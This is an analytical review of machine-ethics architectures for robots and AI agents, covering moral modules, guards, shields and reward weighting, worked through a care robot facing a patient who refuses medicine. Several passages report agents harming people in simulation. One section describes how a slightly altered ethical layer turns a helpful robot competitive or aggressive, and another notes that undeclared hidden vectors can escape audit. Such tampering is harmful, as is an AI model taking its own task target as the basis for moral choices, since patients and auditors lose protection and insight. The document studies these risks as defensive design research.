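The same procedure could refine the robot's rules. Suppose rule 2 has priority, and the robot calls the doctor about a patient who has refused a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. An advisor who agreed with MedEthEx's ethicists that this refusal should stand would return (call the doctor, respect the refusal, the refusal is fully autonomous). The module would add a third rule, ranked above rule 2, that requires respect for fully autonomous refusals. If the robot can tell which refusals are autonomous, it would then accept this patient's refusal but still report a dangerous refusal that stems from depression.

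If the advisor carelessly corrected the module by giving only "the patient refused" as the reason, the module would have to rank rule 1 above rule 2, even though it already ranks rule 2 above rule 1. The logic doesn't allow circular rankings. Baum and colleagues, whose agent learns from feedback in the same way, leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

The triples also help to locate faults. When the advisor objects to an action, the Moral Module can check the action against the set it sent. If the action fitted that set, the rules were wrong. If it didn't, the Decision-Making Module departed from the set and the Guard failed to stop it.

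However, a set of permitted types is a crude way to communicate duties. Suppose the facts trigger two compatible duties: to keep a patient's address private and to avoid discussing his family. The Guard, as Jahn and colleagues define it, accepts any action that fits *some* permitted type. Read literally, this lets the assistant protect the address but still bring up the family. Baum and colleagues avoid the problem in their agent by requiring its next action to be compatible with every duty in the chosen scenario.

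### Conflicts that nobody has ranked

In a second message, the therapy patient repeats his plan and asks the assistant not to intervene. The request also triggers the rule about following the patient's wishes. The duty to report outranks privacy, but it isn't ranked against the patient's wishes, because the earlier case didn't involve any. The Moral Module therefore returns a set of two incompatible types, to report the risk or to follow the wish. By adding one sentence, the patient has made reporting optional when it had been a duty. The set also no longer includes the privacy rule, so if the assistant follows the wish and reports nothing, nothing in the set would stop it from telling the patient's employer where he is, which surely nobody intended.

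The Decision-Making Module chooses between the two types. Jahn and colleagues suggest that it might consider the effect on its own objective, the real risk that the patient will hurt himself, and the chances of a successful intervention. The module must also choose in the case of the refused heart drug when neither rule has priority. In the invented scores from the previous section, calling the doctor earned +2 for the task and accepting the refusal earned 0. A robot built to deliver medicine would therefore call the doctor whenever the rules tie in this way. Its log would accurately show that both actions were permitted and that it chose the call, but not that it used its delivery target to decide whether to accept the patient's refusal.

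This looks like the flattening problem again, in which one function settles both what is useful and what is right. GRACE partly addresses it, because the Decision-Making Module chooses only between courses of action that the rules already support, and it is better placed than a set of rules to estimate the patient's risk of harm. The log also shows the tie as two incompatible types of action, and an advisor who dislikes the outcome can add a priority.

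But the advisor returns feedback only after detecting a violation. If the robot calls the doctor to meet its delivery target, and that happens to be the right choice, the advisor has nothing to correct. The Moral Module then learns no priority, and the delivery target decides the next tie as well. Ties could be common, because ten rules form 45 pairs and each correction ranks one rule above only the others that applied in that case. Nobody seems to have measured how often a realistic set of rules leaves a conflict unresolved.

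Baum and colleagues have their agent choose at random between proper scenarios. This prevents the agent's task from influencing the choice, but few families would accept randomness as a justification. A hospital could instead refer every tie to a nurse, which works when the decision can wait.

On balance, letting the Decision-Making Module settle ties does not defeat the separation between modules, but the separation then holds only for conflicts that somebody has ranked. An auditor can at least measure this limit by counting how often the Moral Module returns incompatible types.

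### An agent that learned two reasons

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested an agent of the kind that Baum and colleagues describe. The agent delivers packages across a bridge in a simulated world, initially a 7-by-7 grid. People wander around, and some fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also knock people off the bridge by walking into them.

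Over 100 episodes, a simulated judge with hard-coded rules taught the agent to rescue people from the water and not to push anyone off the bridge. When these duties conflicted, the judge gave priority to rescue. Separate neural networks learned to deliver packages, carry out rescues and predict which steps would push someone.

In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every package. Someone fell into the water in 631 episodes, and the agent carried out a rescue each time. The two duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and the agent pushed 44 people off the bridge. These pushes followed from the priority the judge had taught but were unnecessary, because the agent could have waited one step for the person on the bridge to move on and still reached the drowning person in time.

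Dargasz trained a monolithic agent, a single network, on a weighted sum of the delivery reward and the moral rewards, with the weight set high enough that moral duties should always come first. This agent pushed nobody and carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes in which someone fell in. It had also learned to wait at the spot where a person would fall, whereas the reason-based agent often ended the episode by finishing its delivery before anyone fell.

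The result is awkward for the modular design because the single network behaved better. Its training reflected the consequences of its actions, while the reasoning module uses only current facts. A better-informed judge could have taught a more precise rule, such as waiting when there is time, but someone would have had to notice that there was time, and the agent would have needed a way to recognize it.

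Dargasz then started every episode in the conflict and made the outcomes uncertain, so that a collision pushed the person off the bridge half the time. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the reason-based agent arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone off the bridge in 456. At 30%, it completed 413 rescues and pushed someone 450 times. The verdict was the same throughout, even though at 30% the agent pushed people into the water more often than it rescued them.

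Dargasz sees some merit in this constancy. A rise in the risk of drowning from 10% to 11% matters little morally, but it could change the behaviour of an agent that maximizes expected reward. She also grants that indifference to consequences may be a serious limitation. In a hospital, this limitation seems to outweigh the merit, because a tenfold difference in risk is often the main reason to treat two refusals differently.

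The modular agent did better than the monolithic agent when the world changed. After Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the modular agent made only 99 rescues in the 396 episodes with a fall, while the monolithic agent's rescues dropped to 61 in 791 such episodes. Dargasz had to retrain only the modular agent's rescue network to make its rescues reliable again, whereas the monolithic agent needed a newly calculated moral weight and complete retraining.

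But the parts were not fully independent. In one world, where a person permanently blocked one of two bridges, Dargasz moved that person to the other bridge. The agent then pushed someone 438 times in 1,000 episodes, and its reasoning module detected no conflict in any of them. The module's rules were fine, but the network that predicted pushes had been trained with the person on the original bridge. Retraining that network stopped the pushes but left the agent with only 586 successful deliveries, because the delivery network kept directing it to the bridge that was now blocked. The agent recovered only after Dargasz retrained the delivery network as well.

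In another test, she trained the delivery network without any moral restriction and added the restriction afterwards, and the agent made none of its 1,000 deliveries. When she trained the network under the restriction from the start, the agent made all of them. She describes this change as a shift away from fully separating the task from moral reasoning. The result also suggests that adding a moral module to a finished agent may not work if the agent itself is left unchanged.

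All these results come from one master's thesis and a toy world. The judge's two rules were already written into the software and no person gave the agent advice, so its success in learning the rules mainly shows that the learning procedure works. The larger test, on a 9-by-9 grid with three bridges and four people, had similar results, with 568 rescues across 577 episodes with a fall, and 40 pushes in 40 conflicts. Dargasz had no monolithic agent to compare it with in that test, because calculating the moral weight took longer than her two-hour limit.

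### Whether the full GRACE has appeared

Jahn and colleagues cite code that Dargasz released in January 2026 for GRACE's two proofs of concept, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. The version of their paper published in the conference proceedings on 15 July 2026 still describes the full implementation as under development.

Besides the loss in task performance, the planned evaluation will measure computing time, how reliably the agent follows its norms in new situations, and how well the system takes advice from real human overseers and justifies its actions. No such evaluation seems to have appeared since. Dargasz's experiments give some small-scale evidence on performance and reliability, but the use of human advice, which matters most for contestability, remains untested.

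### Norms for a theorem prover

The agent that Baum and colleagues describe starts with no rules and learns them from corrections. A hospital might prefer to write its norms down first. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a normative supervisor that starts from written norms. At each step, the supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into a logical theory and passes it to SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions that can have exceptions. SPINdle returns a list of what the theory does and does not prove, including which actions are forbidden.

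The norms include definitions as well as commands. In Neufeld's example from traffic law, drivers may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To recognize the second norm as an exception to the first, a program needs another norm under which turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs one that defines what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object. For the care robot, a designer could write that nodding and then hiding the pill counts as refusing. The family could then find that interpretation on one line and dispute it.

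This logic also distinguishes what the robot may do from what it must do. A designer can write a permission that blocks a prohibition without creating a duty. For example, the robot would normally be forbidden to call the doctor about a refusal, but if serious harm were foreseeable, it would be allowed, though not required, to call. In GRACE's version of the example, rule 2 either requires the call or has no effect.

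Whoever writes the norms also sets the priorities among them. If every available action still breaks a norm, a "lesser evil" component scores the actions by how much of the normative system each one violates, and the supervisor recommends only those with the smallest violation. The choice then doesn't depend entirely on the task, but the scoring method determines the moral trade-off, so an auditor would have to examine it as closely as the norms.

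The original supervisor removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Neufeld's 2022 version instead punishes the agent during training whenever SPINdle proves that its action is forbidden. Training keeps this punishment separate from the reward for the task. Neufeld tested this on a version of Pac-Man in which the character should not eat ghosts, although eating them scores points. The norms required "benevolence" and defined it through further norms, rather than simply banning eating ghosts.

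Neufeld compared two ways of combining the objectives: adding them up with weights, and ranking compliance with the norms against the task. Both produced the same optimal policy, and the size of the punishment made no difference. The agent behaved like earlier agents given the simple ban. So the theorem prover correctly derived the consequences of a more abstract norm, and the agent learned from them. But a game with one moral aim is a poor test of how the supervisor would handle a ward with many conflicting duties.

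When the supervisor is used only in training, the written norms show an auditor what the training aimed at, but the trained policy chooses the action. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the logical theory whether the policy has learned the norms badly.

### Priorities from audiences, stakeholders and votes

GRACE and the normative supervisor each work with one priority order, whoever supplied it. People in a hospital may not share one. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon addressed this in 2003 with value-based argumentation, which evaluates arguments relative to an audience. Each argument promotes a value, and arguments can attack one another. An attack by argument *x* on argument *y* succeeds unless the audience ranks *y*'s value above *x*'s:

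$$x \text{ defeats } y \iff x \text{ attacks } y \ \text{ and not } \ \mathrm{val}(y) \succ \mathrm{val}(x)$$

In the ward example, the argument that the robot should accept the refusal because the patient has the right to decide promotes autonomy. The argument that it should call the doctor because the missed dose is dangerous promotes welfare. The two attack each other, and only the one whose value the audience ranks higher survives. For a doctor who ranks welfare first, the robot should call, while for a patient who ranks autonomy first, it should accept the refusal. If an audience ranks neither value above the other, both attacks succeed and either argument can stand, much as either scenario could without a priority.

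Suppose a nurse points out that the previous dose is still active, so missing this one is harmless. Bench-Capon gives factual arguments precedence over all values, so this one defeats the case for calling the doctor whichever value comes first, and both audiences accept the refusal. This is an advantage over methods that require values to be ranked at the start, since many disputes about patients turn out to be about facts. When a dispute is about values, someone still has to choose which audience's ordering the robot will follow.

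The Jiminy adviser, proposed by Liao, Pardo, Slavkovik and van der Torre, starts with separate sets of norms from several stakeholders, such as a robot's manufacturer, its users and the law. When these norms recommend different actions, Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already resolve the conflict. If they don't, it pools the norms, because one stakeholder's knowledge may undercut another's argument. If that also fails, it applies rules that rank the parties for this kind of situation, such as "for prescription drugs, the doctor's norms come before the manufacturer's". Hospitals already divide authority this way, so these rules may be easier to agree on than a general ranking of autonomy and welfare. But they can make the robot follow the doctor's norms even when the doctor's reason is weak.

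Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021) proposes choosing actions by a vote among moral theories. Each theory assigns scores to the available actions and has a credence, meaning the degree of confidence that the theory is correct. Multiplying scores by credences and adding them up would favour whichever theory uses larger numbers. One of the paper's methods, variance voting, therefore rescales every theory's scores to the same spread before combining them. Ecoffet and Lehman tested their methods in small simulated worlds based on trolley problems, in which an agent can save several people by harming one.

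The invented scores for the refused medicine show how much the rescaling can matter. Let one theory care only about welfare, with scores of −1 for accepting, 0 for reminding and +2 for calling the doctor. Let the other care only about autonomy, with scores of +2, 0 and −2. If *p* is the credence in the welfare theory, then without rescaling the call beats acceptance when

$$2p - 2(1-p) > -p + 2(1-p)$$

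which holds when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If both theories' scores have the same variance across the three actions, the threshold falls to just over 50%. A hospital with 54% confidence in the welfare theory would have its robot accept the refusal under one method and call the doctor under the other.

Voting nearly always produces a winner, so the action selector receives few ties. The priorities come from the credences and the rescaling method, and both are hard to contest. A family can argue about whether foreseeable harm should outweigh a refusal, but it is much less clear how they could show that 54% confidence in a moral theory is too high.

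## How the agent selects an action and a guard checks it

Even when the reasoning module has ruled out some actions, the action selector has to choose among the rest. If it receives only scores and no verdict, it has to do all the weighing itself. In the refused-medicine example, the choice depends heavily on how it weighs the scores. The scores for welfare, autonomy and task are (−1, +2, 0) for accepting the refusal, (0, 0, +1) for a reminder in an hour, and (+2, −2, +2) for notifying the doctor.

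### Five rules applied to the same scores

Let $s_i(a)$ be the score of action *a* on value *i*. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight $w_i$ and picks the action with the highest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\, s_i(a)$$

The robot notifies the doctor if all values have equal weight, and accepts the refusal if autonomy counts twice. It never chooses the reminder under any set of positive weights. A robot that tossed a fair coin between accepting and notifying would score (0.5, 0, 1) on average, which is at least as good as the reminder on every value. Any positively weighted sum is therefore higher for the coin toss than for the reminder, so it must also be higher for at least one of accepting and notifying.

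*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) gives the general form of this limit. Varying the weights can find only policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the averages that policies and their mixtures can achieve. It misses any policy that a mixture of others outperforms.

But no patient receives the average. The coin-tossing robot overrules half its patients, at −2 each. Let *G* be the list of scores from one episode and *u* a function that turns the list into a single number. A designer can then maximize either of two quantities:

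$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big]$$

The first averages the scores over patients and then applies *u*, while the second applies *u* to each patient's scores and then averages. The two can differ only when *u* is not a weighted sum. If *u* penalizes any autonomy score below −1, for example, the coin toss incurs no penalty under the first but is penalized for half the patients under the second. An auditor needs each patient's scores to see this difference, because on average the coin-tossing robot scores the same as the reminding robot on autonomy and better on welfare.

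Strict priority ranks the values and filters the actions by each one in turn. Starting from the set of all actions $A_0$, each step keeps only the actions that do best on the next value:

$$A_k = \{a \in A_{k-1} : s_k(a) \ge s_k(a') \text{ for all } a' \in A_{k-1}\}$$

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) uses a filter of this kind but ranks the parties an action affects, such as humans before robots. The filter can reject an action that harms someone high in the ranking, however much the action benefits those lower down. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

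For the refused medicine, ranking welfare first leaves only notifying after the first step, and ranking autonomy first leaves only accepting, so the other two values don't affect the choice in either case. The reminder isn't the best action on any single value, so it is never chosen under any ranking.

A third kind of rule sets minimum scores and then maximizes the task:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a s_{\text{task}}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{\text{welfare}}(a) \ge -1,\; s_{\text{autonomy}}(a) \ge -1$$

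Notifying fails on autonomy. Accepting and reminding both pass, and reminding has the higher task score, so the robot reminds.

| Selection rule | Action chosen |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Notify |
| Weighted sum, autonomy counted twice | Accept |
| Strict priority, welfare first | Notify |
| Strict priority, autonomy first | Accept |
| Nothing below −1 on welfare or autonomy, then task | Remind |

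The selector therefore contains its own value judgements. A hospital that approved the nine scores without looking at the selection rule would not know which of the three actions the agent would choose.

The threshold rule gives the answer many nurses would choose, but in this example it is also the rule most sensitive to small changes. Suppose the nurse who disputed the −2 for notifying gets it changed to −1. Notifying then meets the threshold and has the highest task value of the actions that do, so the robot calls the doctor. The other four rules would still select the same actions. Thresholds can also rule out every action, as a minimum of +1 on both values would here, and the designer would then have to add a fallback.

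### How large the ethical weight must be

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes one number, so designers who use it have to combine the task and the values into that number. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2022) calculate how much weight the ethical part needs, and they call this the ethical embedding.

They define a moral value by a set of norms and a function that rates actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). Each violation of a norm earns −1, which gives the reward $R_N$. Praiseworthy actions earn their rating, which gives $R_E$. With $R_0$ as the reward for the agent's own task, the agent trains on

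$$R = R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)$$

An ethical policy violates no norm and collects as much praise as possible. The aim is to find the smallest weight $w_e$ above which every optimal policy is ethical and does as well on the task as any ethical policy can.

Their example is a small game in which an agent finds garbage on the way to its goal. It can throw the garbage at another agent, throw it aside or take the time to put it in a bin. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

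| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Optimal when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The method first finds these policies, then picks the two with the highest ethical returns and solves for the weight at which the better one wins:

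$$0.59 + 0.24\,w_e > 1.43 + 0.12\,w_e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_e > 7$$

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1, and the agent learned to use the bin. (The paper later prints the weight as 0.71. This must be a slip, because at that weight the first policy would be optimal.)

They prove that a sufficient weight exists for any finite environment in which at least one ethical policy is possible. Neufeld relies on the same theorem for the Pac-Man agent. The guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, which the agent still has to find, and the agent can violate norms while it learns. The method also assumes that the norms never contradict one another, which excludes genuine dilemmas.

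In the refused-medicine example, if delivery is the robot's own task and the ethical return is the sum of welfare and autonomy, accepting the refusal has an ethical return of 1 and each other action has 0. Accepting beats notifying once the weight exceeds 2, so the embedding would make the robot accept the refusal. But if the designer instead forbids the call (−1), rates the reminder as highly praiseworthy (+1) and gives accepting 0, the reminder wins at any weight above 0.5. The embedding guarantees that the ethical reward prevails over the task, whatever the designer has chosen to reward.

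The weight also depends on the environment, so Dargasz had to recalculate it for her monolithic agent when the environment changed. Recalculating it would be a serious burden on a ward, where patients and prescriptions change every week.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several moral values. In its example, an autonomous vehicle learns to act on safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement is its own objective. The vehicle's behaviour depends on how the designer orders these values, so an auditor would have to examine that judgement too.

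### The ethical governor

The selector's choice may still be wrong, so many designs add a guard. GRACE's Guard, which compares the proposed action with the permitted types, belongs to a line of work that began with military robots. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in machines to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which in 2009 described an ethical governor for autonomous weapons. In outline, it worked as follows:

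1. The governor intercepted any command that involved lethal force.
2. It gathered evidence about the situation and put it into logical form.
3. It checked the command against prohibitions and obligations based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the command violated a prohibition or left an obligation unmet, the governor vetoed it.
4. If the command passed, the governor estimated the collateral damage and looked for a way to reduce it.

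The second step is the hardest, and the group largely avoided it. It assumed that the system could identify targets accurately, and its test scenarios supplied the necessary facts in advance. In the ward, someone would likewise have to record for the governor that a patient who nodded but hid the pill had refused it.

Shim and Arkin later adapted the design for health care. Patients with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss their non-verbal cues and may come to treat them worse. The adapted governor checks for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and uses rules to decide whether to speak or gesture.

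This later version can start an action, which a guard with only a veto cannot. Dennis and Fisher consider this ability important, and the refused medicine shows why. Suppose the selector proposes calling the doctor and the guard blocks the call because of its autonomy score. If the robot then does nothing, it has in effect accepted the refusal. Doing nothing is usually the cautious default for a weapon, but it may harm a patient who misses a heart drug. The designer of a guard therefore also has to decide what the robot does after a veto.

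### Simulating each option before allowing it

A consequence engine evaluates actions by their likely results. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built one around a scenario in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates the movements of both and rates the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision rated 4.

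| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action leaves the person equally safe, the engine allows the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person. In this case the robot moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the person before she reaches the hole. A guard that only prohibited collisions would have blocked this move, and she would have fallen.

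Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots. A second robot stood in for the person, and the hole was a virtual square that only the first robot could detect. The engine ran on a laptop and started a new cycle every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each cycle it could simulate the next 10 seconds for about 30 possible actions.

On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot intercepted it every time. The team then sent two "people" towards the hole at once. In *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield reports that the robot rescued one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. There was time to save one, but the robot sometimes set off towards one, detected the other and changed course until it was too late for both.

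The team had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing between the two people, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. That is a reasonable division of labour, but even a crude rule to stay with whichever person the robot noticed first would probably have saved more people, because the robot could reliably save one person when nobody else was in danger. Winfield and colleagues also implemented the if-then rule as a sum of two terms, one that drew the robot towards its goal and a stronger one that drew it towards anyone in danger. Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights can make such a sum behave like strict priority. But the priority of humans over robots doesn't determine whom to save when two people are in equal danger.

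In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) turned the engine into an "Ethical Layer" that designers can add to an existing robot controller. One module generates alternative actions, a second predicts their outcomes, and a third evaluates the outcomes and can override the controller. They also proposed a module that would explain the robot's choices to people, but did not build it. They tested the layer on a humanoid robot using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must put protecting humans first, obeying them second, and its own safety third.

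The evaluation module gives each party *j* a score based on its predicted final distance *d*, in metres, from a dangerous place:

$$q_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d_j-0.25)}}$$

If nobody has given an order and the person is safe ($q_{\text{human}} > 0.75$), the module adds the robot's score to the person's. In all other cases only the person's score counts. The layer intervenes only if the best and worst available actions differ by more than 0.2. In four experiments, the robot:

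- avoided the dangerous place when it had no orders and the person was safe;
- went there when ordered to;
- intercepted a person who was heading for danger;
- interrupted an order to make such a rescue, then resumed it.

In the second result, the robot obeys an order and walks into danger. The order removes the robot's own safety from the calculation and the person is standing still, so every action gets the same score and the layer does not intervene.

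When two people were in danger, the robot tried to save the slower one. A sensible rescuer would first stop the person closest to danger and then try to reach the other. The layer selected the single action with the best predicted outcome, which favoured the person with more time left. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this, although they had written the few rules themselves. They conclude that designers should formally verify such layers.

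They also argue that the layer could handle a refused medicine. They take a rule from Anderson and Anderson: the robot should accept the refusal if both the benefit of the drug and the harm of missing it are below set thresholds, and otherwise keep reminding the patient. A health worker or a database would supply the predictions. Predicting effects on welfare this way seems feasible, but predicting effects on autonomy is harder. Dennis and Fisher note that simulation works for physical safety but is not effective for establishing risks to human free will and autonomy. The engine, which can simulate where a patient will walk, would need a very different kind of model to predict when a fifth reminder becomes coercive.

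### Shields in reinforcement learning

A shield also looks ahead, but its designers do most of the work before the agent acts. They write down a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm then computes the set *W* of safe states, from which the agent can keep the rule whatever the environment does. While the agent is running, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another safe state:

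$$\mathrm{Allowed}(s) = \{a : s' \in W \text{ for every possible next state } s'\}$$

The agent can choose from this set, or it can propose any action and let the shield replace an unsafe one.

Suppose the ward allows at most three reminders a day and requires an evening reminder about any dose the patient has not taken. The robot has given two reminders by noon and is about to give a third. This breaks neither rule, so a guard that checks only the current action would allow it. But if the patient refuses again, the robot will have to break one of the rules that evening. A shield would therefore block the third reminder at noon.

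The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the designers forgot that patients can hide pills, the shield will treat the state after a patient nods as safe. A shield also accounts for every response in its model, however unlikely, so it can block useful actions that a consequence engine would allow.

Shields can also operate during training, where they prevent violations that the ethical embedding only penalizes. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) classifies approaches as safe reinforcement learning if they require ethical behaviour even during training. Training with the restriction in place also avoids the failure that Dargasz's delivery agent showed when it was restricted only after training.

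The review argues that researchers should accept that such techniques can produce much ethical behaviour, and now concentrate on how to represent ethics as objectives and constraints. The refused medicine example supports this view, because the dispute is about whether calling the doctor belongs on the list of options, and removing it from the list is easy.

### A learned governor for robot arms

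All the guards so far depend on rules or models that people wrote. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, replace most of this with a small language model, which they trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It reads a description of a robot arm's next task and estimates the probability $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ that the task is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score from this number and the model's two output probabilities **p** (safe and unsafe):

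$$R = 0.6\,p_{\text{unsafe}} + 0.2\,\big(1-\max(\mathbf{p})\big) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{p})$$

If the score reaches a set threshold, the governor cancels the task and moves the arm to a safe pose.

The second and third terms are meant to account for the model's uncertainty, but they have little effect. With only two probabilities, which add up to 1, the score always rises with $p_{\text{unsafe}}$. Comparing the score with a threshold therefore gives the same decisions as comparing $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ with a suitable threshold. Making the arm stop whenever the model is unsure would require a different formula.

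The model classified about 73% of the test descriptions correctly. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable tasks and missed 419 unsafe ones, almost a third of the unsafe total. The paper calls these errors consistent with a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter would miss few dangers and raise many false alarms. During training, the model's error on new examples roughly tripled while its error on the training examples fell nearly to zero, which suggests it was memorizing them. The tests used simulated task descriptions and no real robot.

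Even an accurate version would check only the wording of a task. The description "hand the patient the cup" gets the same score whether the patient is reaching for the cup or asleep. The safe pose may also be unsafe if the arm is supporting someone's weight. As a guard for the care robot, this governor would be weaker than a short written rule in the cases the rule covers, but it returns some estimate for cases nobody wrote a rule about.

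### How easily a separate layer can be reversed

Vanderelst and Winfield published a serious objection to their Ethical Layer two years after proposing it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), they had two humanoid robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for the human player and walked towards one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other, an assistant with an Ethical Layer, knew the answer and pointed to the correct button when the player headed for the wrong one.

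The researchers then made a very small change to how the layer evaluated outcomes, and the assistant became competitive. It went to the correct button itself and ignored the player's interests. Another small change made it aggressive, so it directed the player away from the correct button and did nothing when the player was already heading for the wrong one.

Vanderelst and Winfield say this result is hardly surprising. To help people, a robot has to predict what they will do and know what they want, and it can use the same abilities to exploit or harm them. They argue that explicit ethics makes a robot uniquely vulnerable because a few rules govern everything it does. They conclude that the risks raise serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

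They would remove all adjustable ethics settings to prevent mistaken or malicious changes by users and support engineers. To protect against outside attackers, the manufacturer could encrypt the rules, or have the robot check them with a secure server before using them. They doubt either measure would stop a determined attacker prepared to steal the keys. They see no technical remedy for a dishonest manufacturer, though standards and the fear of exposure might help.

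Some of these replies have drawbacks. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield listed adaptability among the advantages of a separate layer, because different users might need different settings. Fixing the settings permanently would remove that adaptability and much of the family's ability to contest a rule. A hospital could instead restrict who may change the rules, require a second person to approve each change, and have the robot refuse to run any version that lacks this approval.

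The designer also has to decide what happens when the check fails. In the 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a failed check disables the robot. In the 2018 version, it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot keeps running. Disabling the care robot could leave a patient without a dose, while disabling only its ethical rules would let it deliver medicine without ethical constraints. It would be safer for the robot to stop and call a nurse.

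Monolithic models avoid only part of the problem. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that attackers can also hack robots without explicit ethics, but argue that turning such robots into weapons is far more difficult. They did not test this claim. It is plausible for a simple robot that cannot predict what people will do, but less convincing for a capable monolithic agent, which also needs to predict people's behaviour to help them. Whoever controls the agent's training can reward harmful conduct. That may take more effort than changing one module, but a dishonest manufacturer has the means to do it, and outsiders would have no written rule to inspect.

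An integrity check can compare an agent's written rules or neural network weights with an approved copy. If a rule has changed, a nurse can read both versions and see what the robot would now do to a patient who refuses, whereas a difference in weights shows only that something has changed.

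## What passes between the modules

An integrity check can confirm that nobody has altered the care robot's rules, but the rules affect a patient only through the messages the modules exchange. The interface is the declared list of messages one module may send to another. It determines what the receiver can do with a value judgement and how much of that judgement an auditor can read later.

### From a single number to a hidden vector

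When the patient refuses the dose, the value and reasoning modules could describe the three options to the action selector in several formats:

| Message | Example | What the receiver can do with it | What a person can read in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Notify 2, accept 1, remind 1 | Rank the options | The ranking, but not the values behind it |
| Vector of scores | Notify (+2, −2, +2) | Apply weights, priorities or thresholds | Which values favour or oppose each option |
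| Set of permitted action types | {accept, remind} | Discard every action that fits neither type | What the robot was allowed to do |
| Text | "The pill makes her sick. Offer it again after lunch." | Use details that no designer planned for, if it can interpret language | The full content, but not how the receiver will interpret it |
| Gradient | A numerical sign that a quieter voice would score higher | Adjust an action, or its own weights, to raise the score | Very little without further analysis |
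| Hidden vector | 1,000 unlabelled numbers | Use anything the numbers encode | Nothing directly |

A gradient lists how much the score would change if each number describing the action changed slightly. The selector can use a gradient for the volume and speed of a spoken reminder to improve it step by step instead of trying variants at random. Developers also use gradients to adjust a module's weights during training. Only a module whose output varies smoothly with its input can supply a useful gradient. A default rule either applies or doesn't, so ordinary training signals can't pass through a reasoning module built from such rules.

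The formats also differ in capacity. A verdict that permits or forbids each of three action types has eight possible forms, so it carries at most three bits. A vector of 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers can carry up to 16,000 bits. It could record the slurred speech that makes a doctor's visit urgent, but it could also carry information that nobody declared.

Text is the easiest format to read, but a fluent explanation may have little to do with the decision. In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) therefore propose that a system choose its governing rule and its action before it writes any prose. It would log the rule, the type of conflict, its severity, what was sacrificed and whether the user must be told, each in its own field. A hospital could then count how often its robot sacrificed autonomy last month, which is hard to do with free text. Their toy benchmark checks only whether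 a system follows the framework, and they leave the comparison with people's moral judgements to future work.

### Fitting descriptions to events

Values apply to actions under a description. Jahn and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the same movement is moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Only some of these descriptions matter morally. The robot's selector, however, issues motor commands, calls and words. Someone or something has to decide whether a concrete action falls under an abstract description such as "respects the patient's refusal", and this step is known as grounding. Jahn and colleagues write it as

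$$a \models_s \varphi$$

which means that action *a*, carried out in state *s*, fits action type φ. The state matters because "I will have to tell the doctor" may inform one patient and threaten another. When the outcome is uncertain, the selector may be able to estimate only the probability that an action will turn out to fit.

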